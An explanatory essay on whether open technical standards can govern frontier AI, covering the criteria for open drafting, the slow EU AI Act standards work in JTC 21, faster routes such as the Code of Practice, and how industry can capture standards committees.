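# Open standards as a governance tool for frontier AI

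## What open standards are and how they could govern AI

A standard is a document in which a recognised group sets out requirements or methods that others can follow, and that can be used to check whether they did. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, gives the simple example of the √2:1 ratio between the sides of A4 paper, which many countries have adopted. An open standard is one that outsiders can help draft, anyone can read for free, and anyone may implement. Most of the protocols that carry email and web pages are open standards.

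Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers have proposed standards as a way to govern it since at least 2019, and its developers have recently taken up the idea. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to write open specifications for checking AI systems. OpenAI also reportedly plans a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with Google and Anthropic (Stan, 2026). Standards are attractive because a legislature can require a company to control serious risks but is badly placed to specify which risks, which tests and what result is good enough. It is much less clear whether standards can settle those questions for frontier AI, and whether open standards would do it better.

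People use the word "standard" loosely. The AI Standards Hub reserves it for documents produced by consensus and approved by a recognised body. OMB (2016), the White House budget office, defines it more broadly in Circular A-119, its instructions to US agencies on using standards. Its definition includes rules and guidelines for common and repeated use, definitions of terms, test methods and data formats, but excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. Under that definition, an AI company's statement of ethical principles is not a standard. A safety policy that one developer writes for itself is harder to classify, because it may be quite detailed but no one else has agreed to it. Engineers also use the term "specification" for any technical document precise enough to build or test against, whether or not a standards body has adopted it.

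### Open to whom, and for what

A standard can be open in who may help draft it, who may read it and who may use it, and it can be open in one of these ways but not the others. A committee that outsiders may join can still charge for its standards. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, three AI governance researchers, noted in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that standards regulators rely on often cost hundreds of dollars each. A standard that is free to read may describe a patented technique, so that anyone who builds it owes a royalty.

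Formal bodies can be open in more than one of these ways. In April 2020 DIN, the German standards institute, published DIN SPEC 3105, on the technical documentation of open-source hardware. According to *Standardisation of practices in Open Source Hardware* (2020), it was the first German standard to combine an open licence with an open drafting process. Anyone may copy and adapt the text, and users who have tried it in the field can submit a new version to DIN.

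Three official lists set out criteria for a good process. In 2000, a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on one of them, which has six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", meaning help for poorer countries to take part. *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) explains that a trade treaty directs governments to base their technical regulations on "relevant international standards" without specifying which ones are relevant. The principles help governments decide, but the committee does not monitor compliance, and standards bodies declare their own. For instance, ISO/IEC JTC 1 is the joint information-technology committee of ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards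 bodies. Its *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* describes its procedures as a safeguard for the six principles.

The internet's engineers have their own list, the OpenStand principles: due process, broad consensus, transparency, balance and openness. The leaders of five organisations, including the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, signed the principles in August 2012, and the text appears in *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013). Circular A-119 has a third list, which carries some legal weight because US agencies must use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical. For its standards to qualify, a body must have openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

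| | WTO principles (2000) | OpenStand (2012) | OMB Circular A-119 (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may draft | Relevant bodies of WTO members, where possible through one delegation per territory | All interested and informed parties | Interested parties, with no single interest dominating |
| Who may read | Interested parties must have easy access to essential information; bodies may charge fees if they do so impartially | Everyone, for implementation; no rule on price | Agencies judge case by case whether a text is "reasonably available" |
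| Who may implement | No rule on patents | Anyone, on terms from royalty-free to a fair and reasonable fee | Anyone, royalty-free or for a reasonable royalty |
| Where its force comes from | Governments use it as a basis for regulation | Voluntary adoption in the market | Agencies use it in regulation and purchasing |

The lists differ most on who can participate. A researcher at a small safety nonprofit can join an OpenStand process directly, but the WTO's principles open participation to national standards bodies, so the researcher must first get onto a delegation.

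All three are looser than the ordinary meaning of "open". OMB tells agencies to consider what a copy costs and who can afford it, but says that no single missing factor should stop an agency from using a standard. So a committee could meet all of these criteria and still charge for the standard. It could also include a patented method, with a royalty that a large AI company could easily pay but a university group might not be able to afford.

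The OpenStand signatories rely on the market to get standards adopted. That suits network protocols, because a company that adopts one can connect to everybody else. But a safety rule mostly burdens the company that adopts it and benefits other people, so market uptake is weak evidence of whether the rule is any good. The WTO committee also asks international bodies not to duplicate each other's work, whereas the OpenStand signatories accept any standard that finds adopters, whatever its formal status. Duplication may do little harm among formats, but it would let a developer choose the mildest of several safety standards.

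### Open standards and open models

An open standard is a text, which a company can implement in open-source software or in code that it never shows anyone. Applied to AI models, the word "open" has several meanings, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) ranks by how much the developer releases. A fully open-source system comes with everything needed to reproduce it, including the training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires less: the weights (the numbers that training produces), the architecture, the code for running the model and sufficiently detailed information about the data. An open-weight model comes with the weights and the code for running it but no training data. Below that are partially open models, whose developers release some components and restrict others.

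None of these grades indicates whether the developer met a safety requirement. A company can publish the weights of a model it never tested, or keep its weights private and still submit to a publicly available test. Releasing weights also carries a different risk from publishing a standard, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, while a standards body can revise a bad standard.

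### Kinds of requirement

Some standards are meant to let separately built systems work together. SPDX 3.0 is an open format for listing what a piece of software contains. A company can use its AI and dataset profiles to produce an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's parts. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), written by people who worked on the standard, reports that practitioners pushed back against early drafts that tried to capture every detail, because most organisations keep no such records. A question at a 2023 conference panel led the group to replace free text with structured fields, so that users could query entries such as energy consumption.

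A measurement standard specifies how to measure something but not what score is acceptable. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the example of ISO/IEC TS 4213, which sets out methods for assessing how well machine-learning systems sort things into categories.

Management standards apply to an organisation rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI example, requires an organisation to establish roles and a process for handling risk, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes. A company could in principle meet these requirements conscientiously and still release a model that behaves badly.

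A performance standard specifies the required result and lets the builder choose the method. IEEE 7001, from 2021, is close to a performance standard because it defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. A buyer can ask for a given level without telling the manufacturer how to reach it.

OMB and the WTO committee both prefer performance standards where they are feasible. The case for them is strong in AI because techniques for making models safe change quickly, and a standard that prescribes one technique will become outdated along with it. But a performance standard needs a test that measures the right thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists lack of scientific or technical consensus among the main types of unsolved problem in the field, and adds that existing risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI systems.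 Without an agreed test, it is tempting to write a process standard instead, because an auditor can at least verify that required steps, such as risk committee meetings, took place.

### From requirement to consequence

A standard can govern developers only if it is part of a system that sets a requirement, tests whether a developer meets it, produces evidence from that test that other people can trust, and imposes consequences based on that evidence.

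Suppose a standard forbids the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. The test has to specify who counts as a novice, how long the novice gets, which tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on. A score alone is not enough evidence. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (June 2026) has a sensible list of what outside evaluators of frontier models increasingly need to disclose: the system they tested, its access to tools, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the resources they had and the checks they ran on the results. Somebody then has to act on a bad result by blocking the release, fining the company or refusing to buy.

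The checking step in the middle of this chain is called conformity assessment. OMB's definition includes laboratory testing, inspection, certification by an outside body, and a supplier's own declaration that its product complies. A developer's declaration and an independent audit can therefore both count as conformity assessment, though the audit is much stronger evidence.

Agarwal and Nene divide the chain into five layers: laws, standards, standardised assessment procedures, tools and metrics for the assessment, and certification. For AI fairness, they cite existing work on standards and assessment. For AI incident reporting, they found that most jurisdictions lack legal mandates, a standard taxonomy, systematic procedures and certification. Frontier safety also has gaps in the later layers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how ready countries are to govern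 frontier AI, finds that technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability are relatively weak, even as governance moves from statements of principle towards rules. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on how to measure the impact of AI standards, which distinguishes outputs from outcomes and goals. A finished standard is an output, so counting standards is a poor way to find out whether AI has become safer.

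The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that frontier AI needs standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. He defines a standard as any detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", which includes industry best practices and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He points out that a formal technical standard may be behind a paywall, and that few people may read it or care about it.

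To give companies an incentive to comply, he would prefer that the US and the EU agree on standards and fine violators. But he wants several sources of pressure at once, such as government purchasing rules, insurers' conditions and investors' checks, partly because many independent sources are harder to capture than one. For evidence of compliance, he looks to disclosure by the company, assessment by outsiders and protection for whistleblowers. If employees can safely report a flagrant violation, the absence of reports is some evidence that none has occurred.

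This scheme does not strictly require openness. A government could agree on a secret standard with each developer, fine those who broke it and send in inspectors with security clearances, and all three parts would be in place. But Brundage also wants competitors and the public to be reassured, and a secret standard would do little to reassure them because they could not find out what a company had complied with.

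### The early case, and what is in dispute

O'Keefe and colleagues started from a simple plan for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The plan was to find the technical measures that make catastrophic failure less likely, then make sure that everyone at the frontier adopts them. Standards link finding these measures to getting them adopted. In the United States, they wrote, informal networks of industry experts first converge on good practice. Private standards bodies turn some of that practice into standards, lawmakers write some of the standards into regulation by reference, and international bodies try to harmonise the results across countries.

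They argued, mainly on empirical grounds, that privately written standards are one of the main sources of compulsory safety measures and will probably stay so, and that people who worry about advanced AI should therefore take part in developing them. They did not claim that this is the best way to regulate a technology. They thought standards would help even if no law required them. A standard gives outsiders a minimum against which to judge developers, makes good practice easier to copy, and lets rival companies work together on safety with less legal risk, since US antitrust law gives special protection to genuine standards work.

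The same post lists drawbacks, including heavy industry representation, slow procedure, weak democratic accountability and paid access. Its ideal standards body would publish everything free and in several languages, start and update standards very rapidly, estimate how far each one reduces worst-case risk, and forbid developers to infer that a system is safe because they have completed a checklist. Openness and speed conflict somewhat, because open drafting requires giving everyone notice, time to object and a right of appeal. In a footnote, the three share the worry that such requirements could delay safety standards or distract from them.

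Perhaps the best objection came in a comment under the post, from someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards. The commenter argued that standards have difficulty influencing the leaders in a field and are most useful for spreading the leaders' good practices to everyone else. Frontier developers are by definition the leaders. If one of them is more careful than the others, a standard that raises the rest to its level would still be worth having, although a committee cannot standardise a safety method that nobody has invented.

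The case for openness rests on three claims. One is that outsiders who can read a requirement or a test will find flaws that its drafters missed. Another is that the public, journalists and courts can hold a developer to a rule they can read. The last is that common rules spread, and trade law helps because WTO members must generally use relevant international standards as a basis for regulation. McDaniels and colleagues found that a quarter of the 260 regional trade agreements they examined also commit the parties to the six principles. This is evidence that countries accept rules about how to write standards, but only weak evidence that companies will follow the standards.

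Critics object that setting standards takes too long. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that standards were slow but regulation was even slower. They may be right, but that may not help if models change faster than either.

Capture is the charge that regulated companies end up steering the rules. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) contains a version of this charge that more openness would not resolve. Large corporations can pay employees to work on standards full time, and small firms and public-interest groups mostly cannot. Worse, the questions governments are handing to AI standards bodies are "anything but purely technical". Engineers have authority on how to measure a risk, but much less authority to decide how much of that risk everyone else should bear.

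Standards could also create false assurance. A frontier developer could display a certificate for a management standard written for narrower systems, and customers could mistake it for proof that the model is safe.

The remaining objection is that openness helps attackers. A published test for dangerous knowledge may reveal some of that knowledge, and a detailed description of a safeguard shows attackers what they have to get around. Publication can also make a test unreliable if developers train their models on the questions. How serious these problems are depends on what has to stay secret, because a standards body can publish a rule and the method for testing it while keeping the questions private.

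## How a standard is drafted and how long it takes

A standards body can be slow because its rules prescribe waiting periods or because its members disagree. Shorter waiting periods do little to resolve disagreement, so it helps to know which step is delaying a draft.

### Three drafting procedures

ISO and its European counterparts CEN and CENELEC, which work together on AI, use much the same committee procedure. Somebody proposes a work item, and the national standards bodies on the committee vote on whether to accept it. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it until the group can agree. The draft then goes out for public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and pass on comments from people in their countries. The working group answers the comments. Finally, the members vote formally to accept or reject the text, which they can no longer rewrite.

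ISO develops standards on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Translation and voting take up part of that time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) follows a draft standard on how AI systems should keep logs. ISO registered the draft on 17 September 2025, allowed two months for translation and scheduled a three-month ballot from 18 November. After those five months, comments on the draft still have to be answered.

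The IETF, which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no national delegations. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its author updates it. If enough people in a working group want to pursue the idea, the group adopts the draft and debates it, mostly on a public mailing list. The group's chairs then judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which requires the group to consider every objection on its merits but not to satisfy every objector. The IETF then calls for comments more widely, and a steering group of senior engineers reviews the text before publication.

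"Running code" is the other half of the IETF's motto. A specification can usually become a Proposed Standard before anyone has implemented it, but to reach the top grade, Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that work together. Engineers often build a protocol while they are still drafting it, so they find ambiguities before the text is final. AI safety has no obvious equivalent. Engineers can test whether two programs exchange data, but a committee may wait years to learn whether a clause on risk management helps.

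A consortium sets its own rules. Typically, companies agree on a charter and patent terms, their engineers write a specification, and a steering committee approves it. No national body has to vote. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has produced safety benchmarks for AI models. A consortium that wants formal status can later submit its text to ISO and IEC as a Publicly Available Specification. The group behind SPDX, the format for software inventories, did this, and ISO and IEC published an earlier version as an international standard in 2021. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this route and other fast tracks risk corporate capture because the text gets less rigorous scrutiny. They add that even the fast tracks are slow compared with AI development.

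A formal committee loses some time to ballots even when its members get on well. The IETF has few ballots to wait for and loses most of its time in the working group. A consortium avoids much of the argument by choosing its members, but it may only be postponing that argument until it asks everyone else to adopt the result.

### Why agreement takes so long

The economist Timothy Simcoe examined the IETF's disagreements in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF became much slower at producing standards, while the internet turned from a largely academic network into a commercial one. The IETF keeps public records of its drafts and mailing lists, so Simcoe could measure how long working groups took to turn a draft into a published document. He estimated how commercial each group was from the email addresses on its mailing list.

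Simcoe found that more commercial participation in the IETF went with longer delays for standards, but not for the informational and experimental documents that the same working groups produce. Companies have less reason to fight over those documents because they lack the status of a standard. He made this comparison because companies may be drawn to the hardest technical problems, so a simple correlation between their participation and delay would have proved little. He concluded that the slowdown was linked to conflict over who would profit from the choice of standard. In his model, participants hold out for a version closer to their own technology, even though everyone loses by waiting.

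Simcoe studied compatibility standards, where most companies want some standard in the end. A company that expects a safety rule to cost it money may prefer none, in which case it benefits from delay. We cannot infer from his estimates how large that effect would be for AI, but they are a reason to expect safety standards to take even longer unless something outside the committee forces agreement.

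### The European AI standards

In Europe, the outside pressure came from the AI Act. The Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to conform with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards by April 2025. The request now covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee's leaders knew this deadline was ambitious. The committee's slides, *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, include a heading about how to build solid standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years".

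The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the committee missed both the April deadline and the new August deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025. The April 2025 edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) still said that drafts were expected to enter public consultation one after another that summer. It also mentioned that JTC 21 had just issued a health and safety paper with tips for experts whose workloads were causing them stress.

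By then the committee had hundreds of experts from 35 countries, Adam Leon Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and tracks the standards closely, describes heated disputes over working methods and rules of participation. In another post, Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, the difficulty of reaching consensus in such a large group, and a request for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. I think the last reason matters most for frontier AI, because no change in procedure would remove it.

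 The European standards bodies could only change the procedure, and in autumn 2025 they did.

On 30 September their Technical Board, which oversees the programme, stopped registering new AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request. Two weeks later it went further, with what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an "exceptional package of measures". A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If a draft did well at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

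Normally, someone who spots an error during the enquiry gets an answer before the standard is published. The exceptional procedure leaves comments for later, so companies could already be relying on the faulty text by the time the committee corrected it.

Several people who led the drafting of individual standards wrote to ask for the consensus process to be reinstated. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note, adds that the fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which consensus was proving particularly difficult. The board therefore shortened discussion of the subjects that most needed it. CEN and CENELEC replied in effect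 that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. ETUC reported that the committee's chair then drew up a plan to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account.

### Where the time went

EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), the only standard JTC 21 has finished, can be used to estimate how much time such shortcuts save. It sets out how a provider of high-risk AI should run its quality management system, including documentation and control over an AI system's whole life cycle. The early dates below come from Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the dates of adoption and legal effect come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

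| Step | Period | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request to approved work item | May 2023 to October 2024 | 17 |
| Drafting | October 2024 to October 2025 | 12 |
| Public enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 |
| Answers to comments and formal vote | January to June 2026 | 5 |
| Adoption | June to July 2026 | 1 |
| Commission's review and citation in the Official Journal | July to October 2026 | 3 |

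The total is 41 months, within the three to five years that the committee's slides gave as normal. The longest wait came before the project formally existed, probably in part because the Commission sent its request before the AI Act was final. The Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, because, as the European Commission explains, its goals and definitions do not match what the Act requires.

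Skipping the formal vote and the answers to comments would have saved at most about five of the 41 months. This standard seems to have gone through the vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. It was also the draft that least needed a shortcut, because the working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the board began the meeting that approved the exceptional measures.

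EN 18286, published in July 2026, covers only one of the ten areas, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition of the cybersecurity draft from July. The groups working on datasets and bias had not expected to have working drafts until December 2025. The board wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but in late October the Parliament's researchers found that all except EN 18286 were still in development.

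### What the delay cost

The late standards helped delay the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, now have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI inside regulated products has to comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Parliament says the Omnibus gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the postponement.

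Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies could in theory have shown compliance in another way, but legislators chose not to require that. This spared small companies a large expense, but it set an awkward precedent. A company that wants to delay a legal duty now has a reason to want the committee to work slowly, whether or not anyone on JTC 21 acted on it.

The episode also weakens one defence of standards, from O'Keefe and colleagues, who thought that regulation was even slower. The AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication, slightly less than EN 18286 took from request to citation. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication. Changing a date is much easier than defining good data, but legislators acted quickly once they decided the matter was urgent.

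Between the request in May 2023 and the start of the enquiry in October 2025, Anthropic released Claude 2, 3 and 4. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and in between introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Google launched its Gemini models and reached version 2.5. All three companies had released newer generations by the time the Commission cited the standard.

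This matters less than it sounds for a quality management standard, because a duty to document design decisions applies to GPT-5 as well as it did to GPT-4. It matters much more for definitions and tests. In October 2025, ISO and IEC's AI committee was still only planning to amend its 2022 vocabulary standard to cover agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The committee was also still developing its specification for red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

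The European standards are for high-risk systems, not for frontier models as such. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models, and relied on a faster instrument instead.

### Faster routes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts and collected comments on each. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline but only a little over nine months after drafting began.

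The Code had more participants than JTC 21 but took less than a quarter as long as EN 18286, so a large number of participants does not by itself make drafting slow. Whether participants can delay the text seems to matter more. Those working on the Code could comment, but the chairs decided what to write, and the text did not have to pass a vote of national standards bodies.

This also helps to explain why, according to some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, efforts to include more people had slowed formal standard-setting. Many participants could not attend consistently, they said, and newcomers reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. One interviewee estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A newcomer's objection can stop a draft under a consensus rule, whereas the chairs could note it and move on under the Code's procedure,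 which is quicker but gives the newcomer less power.

The Code also has less legal force. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. It would be hard to justify giving that effect to a text that thirteen people controlled, even if their judgement was good.

NIST is trying to save time at the start of the drafting process. In its "zero drafts" pilot, the agency collects ideas from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The standards body then follows its usual procedure, so its members keep their votes and their right to object. The pilot's topics include documentation of models and datasets, and methods of testing AI.

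The drafting stage looks like a better target for saving time than the formal vote. EN 18286 took 29 of its 41 months to reach public enquiry, and a decent draft at the outset could have shortened that period. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies should gradually make more use of zero drafts. But committee members can reopen anything in a text they did not write. Some civil society participants also told Roberts and Ziosi that commenting on early drafts was no substitute for participating fully in the process.

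### What is ready to standardise

Another answer that supporters of standards give to the charge of slowness is to write performance standards, which can outlast any particular technique as long as somebody keeps the test up to date. Roberts and Ziosi contrast AI with shipping containers, which can be built and tested using only a standard on dimensions and performance. They argue that a standard for advanced AI can describe the evaluation process but needs more detailed specifications underneath, such as MLCommons's benchmarks. A performance standard therefore leaves the fast-changing part of the work to whoever writes the specifications.

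Scheduled revision is another answer. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and JTC 21 planned to start on the next version of any fast-tracked standard immediately after publication. But a revision also needs agreement, and it may be less urgent once a version exists. Smith points out that the revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and suggests that AI might be harder to standardise than cement.

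Roberts and Ziosi largely accept that formal bodies are too slow for the frontier. They recommend that these bodies stick to well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and produce fairly general standards on processes and management, while more agile organisations write the technical specifications for "leading-edge" issues. Their case study is bias in language models, and they do not claim that it represents every area of AI. Bias is an especially hard case in one respect, because people disagree about what fairness is as well as how to measure it. One interviewee said that a standard built on a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in selection would be illegal to use in Britain.

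JTC 21's experience still fits that argument. The committee finished its management standard first, after unanimous agreement on the draft, while the groups on datasets and bias were still working towards their first drafts. Expertise was available on all three subjects, but only management was mature enough for quick agreement on requirements.

Roberts and Ziosi do not think newer bodies should replace ISO in AI, even though ISO made the same retreat to established issues in the 1990s, after the IETF had beaten it to the internet's standards. They argue that internet standards connected systems, which gave companies their own reasons to cooperate. Safety standards lack that incentive, but formal bodies can supply some of it through their working relationships with governments and their established certification schemes.

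For frontier AI, Roberts and Ziosi look to consortia and to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes employ people who can develop evaluation methods quickly, and a standards body could refer to those methods instead of inventing its own. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the institutes and standards bodies were weak, although two consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already had formal liaisons with ISO and IEC's AI committee.

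This division of labour is probably the most realistic way to keep tests current, but it also moves some of the hardest decisions out of the consensus process. If a standard requires a developer to test for dangerous biological knowledge, and an institute chooses the test and the pass mark, the institute's staff in practice decide how much risk is acceptable. A standards committee would have taken years to make that decision, but it would have had to answer anyone who objected.

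## Who writes the requirements, and the risk of capture

Anyone may object in an open committee, but a useful objection has to come from someone who has read the drafts, understands the technology and can return for the next meeting. The companies that will have to follow the standard have the most reason to pay for such a person. They can therefore capture a committee without bribes or closed doors, even if it follows its own rules.

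### How a committee that anyone can join gets captured

The usual explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose that dropping one test from a safety standard would save each of five AI companies $20 million a year, and would impose an expected cost of $2 a year on each of 200 million people. The public would lose four times what the companies gain. But each company would pay a few engineers to argue against the test, and hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it to save $2.

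Taking part in standards work requires staff time even when membership is free. OpenAI says it participates in the AI committee of ISO and IEC, a consortium led by NIST, the IETF and several industry coalitions. With Appia, that makes nine bodies. If each took a quarter of one person's time, OpenAI would need a little over two staff, which might be the whole technical team of a small charity.

The regulated companies also have most of the expertise. Few people outside them have trained a frontier model or watched one fail before release. When a developer's engineer tells a committee that a proposed test is unworkable, the other members may have no way to check. The engineer may be sincere and right, so a committee cannot solve the problem by excluding developers.

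Capture can make a standard too strict as well as too weak. A large developer might most prefer a rule that is cheap to follow, but its second choice could be a rule too expensive for its smaller rivals. A leading company's support for strict standards is therefore poor evidence of its motives, because it could support the same text out of sincere concern or to hold back competitors.

### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

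Suppose that meeting a standard costs a developer of any size $5 million a year: $2 million for record-keeping and risk staff, $2 million for outside tests and $1 million for an audit. These figures are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to any fixed cost.

| | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $40 billion | $5 million | 0.0125% |
| Small laboratory | $25 million | $5 million | 20% |

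As a share of revenue, the small laboratory's cost is 1,600 times larger, because its revenue is 1,600 times smaller. If the committee added requirements that doubled the cost, the large laboratory would hardly notice, but the small one would have to spend 40% of its revenue. Real costs are not entirely fixed, since a company with more models needs more tests. But even if the large laboratory paid the full $5 million for each of ten models, it would spend only 0.125% of its revenue.

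Developers of open-weight models have two further problems. The first is that a university group may earn nothing from a model it gives away, so the whole cost has to come out of a grant. The second is that some safety measures only work on a company's own servers. A company that runs its model as a service can log requests and close an abusive account, but a developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. A rule that requires every developer to monitor users would in effect ban open weights, even if nobody on the committee had proposed one.

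A performance standard would be fairer. The committee could require that a model not give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, even after the modifications someone could make to downloaded weights. An open-weight developer could then try to comply in another way, such as filtering the training data. That would probably still be harder than monitoring a service, but the extra difficulty would reflect a real difference in risk.

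Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. It makes more sense to apply the rule above a capability threshold, which most small developers never reach, and to subsidise testing for the few that do. This gives whoever sets the threshold a good deal of power over who competes.

### Who sits on the European committee

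For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, identified 143 members of JTC 21, the committee whose late drafts helped postpone parts of the AI Act. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

This is good evidence that companies were present in much larger numbers, but weaker evidence that they got the requirements they wanted. The committee had hundreds of experts by 2025, so the 143 may not be typical. A head count also gives the same weight to someone who edits a draft and someone who rarely attends. National standards bodies cast the formal votes. Proving capture would require comparing successive drafts with each company's comments, but the committee keeps its working documents private.

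### Packed votes

A clear case of capture in an open body occurred at the National Fire Protection Association, a private US organisation whose electrical safety code many states adopt into law. In 1980 its members were to vote on a proposal to allow wider use of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Anyone could join and vote at the annual meeting, so makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to do so, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from antitrust law for its part in this.

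ISO went through something similar with OOXML, the file format of Microsoft Office. Governments had begun to favour open document formats, and a rival format already had ISO's approval. The industry association Ecma submitted Microsoft's specification of about 6,000 pages to a fast-track procedure. Approval needed the support of two thirds of the committee's participating national members, with no more than a quarter of all national votes against. In September 2007 the specification failed both tests, with 53% in favour and 26% against.

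Before that ballot, about ten countries upgraded to participating membership, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, mostly Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just in time to vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners incentives to take part. Because one company had voted twice, the Swedish institute annulled the result, and Sweden abstained.

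The national bodies had sent thousands of comments. Delegates met for five days in February 2008 to deal with them but ran out of time, so they settled most of the proposed changes in a single written ballot without discussion. The format then passed with 75% in favour and 14% against. ISO and IEC rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

Microsoft's opponents, above all IBM, also lobbied, and the comments improved the text. But both episodes showed that when membership is open, a company with enough money can bring in new voters faster than a committee can develop a shared view. A waiting period between joining and voting would have stopped the cruder tactics in both cases, but it would be less effective against a company that can afford to keep a dozen people on a committee for years.

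### Losing in the open

Nobody needed to pack the vote in a dispute at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard interface that lets a browser pass protected video to a copy-protection module. The module could stay secret even though the interface would be public.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined the consortium to oppose the interface. US law restricts breaking copy protection, so researchers who exposed a security flaw in a module risked a lawsuit. The group proposed a compromise in which members would promise not to use that law against people doing otherwise lawful work. The consortium did not require the promise, and its director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the interface in July 2017. After an appeal, 108 members voted for the interface, 57 voted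 against it and 20 abstained. The consortium published the standard that September, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned.

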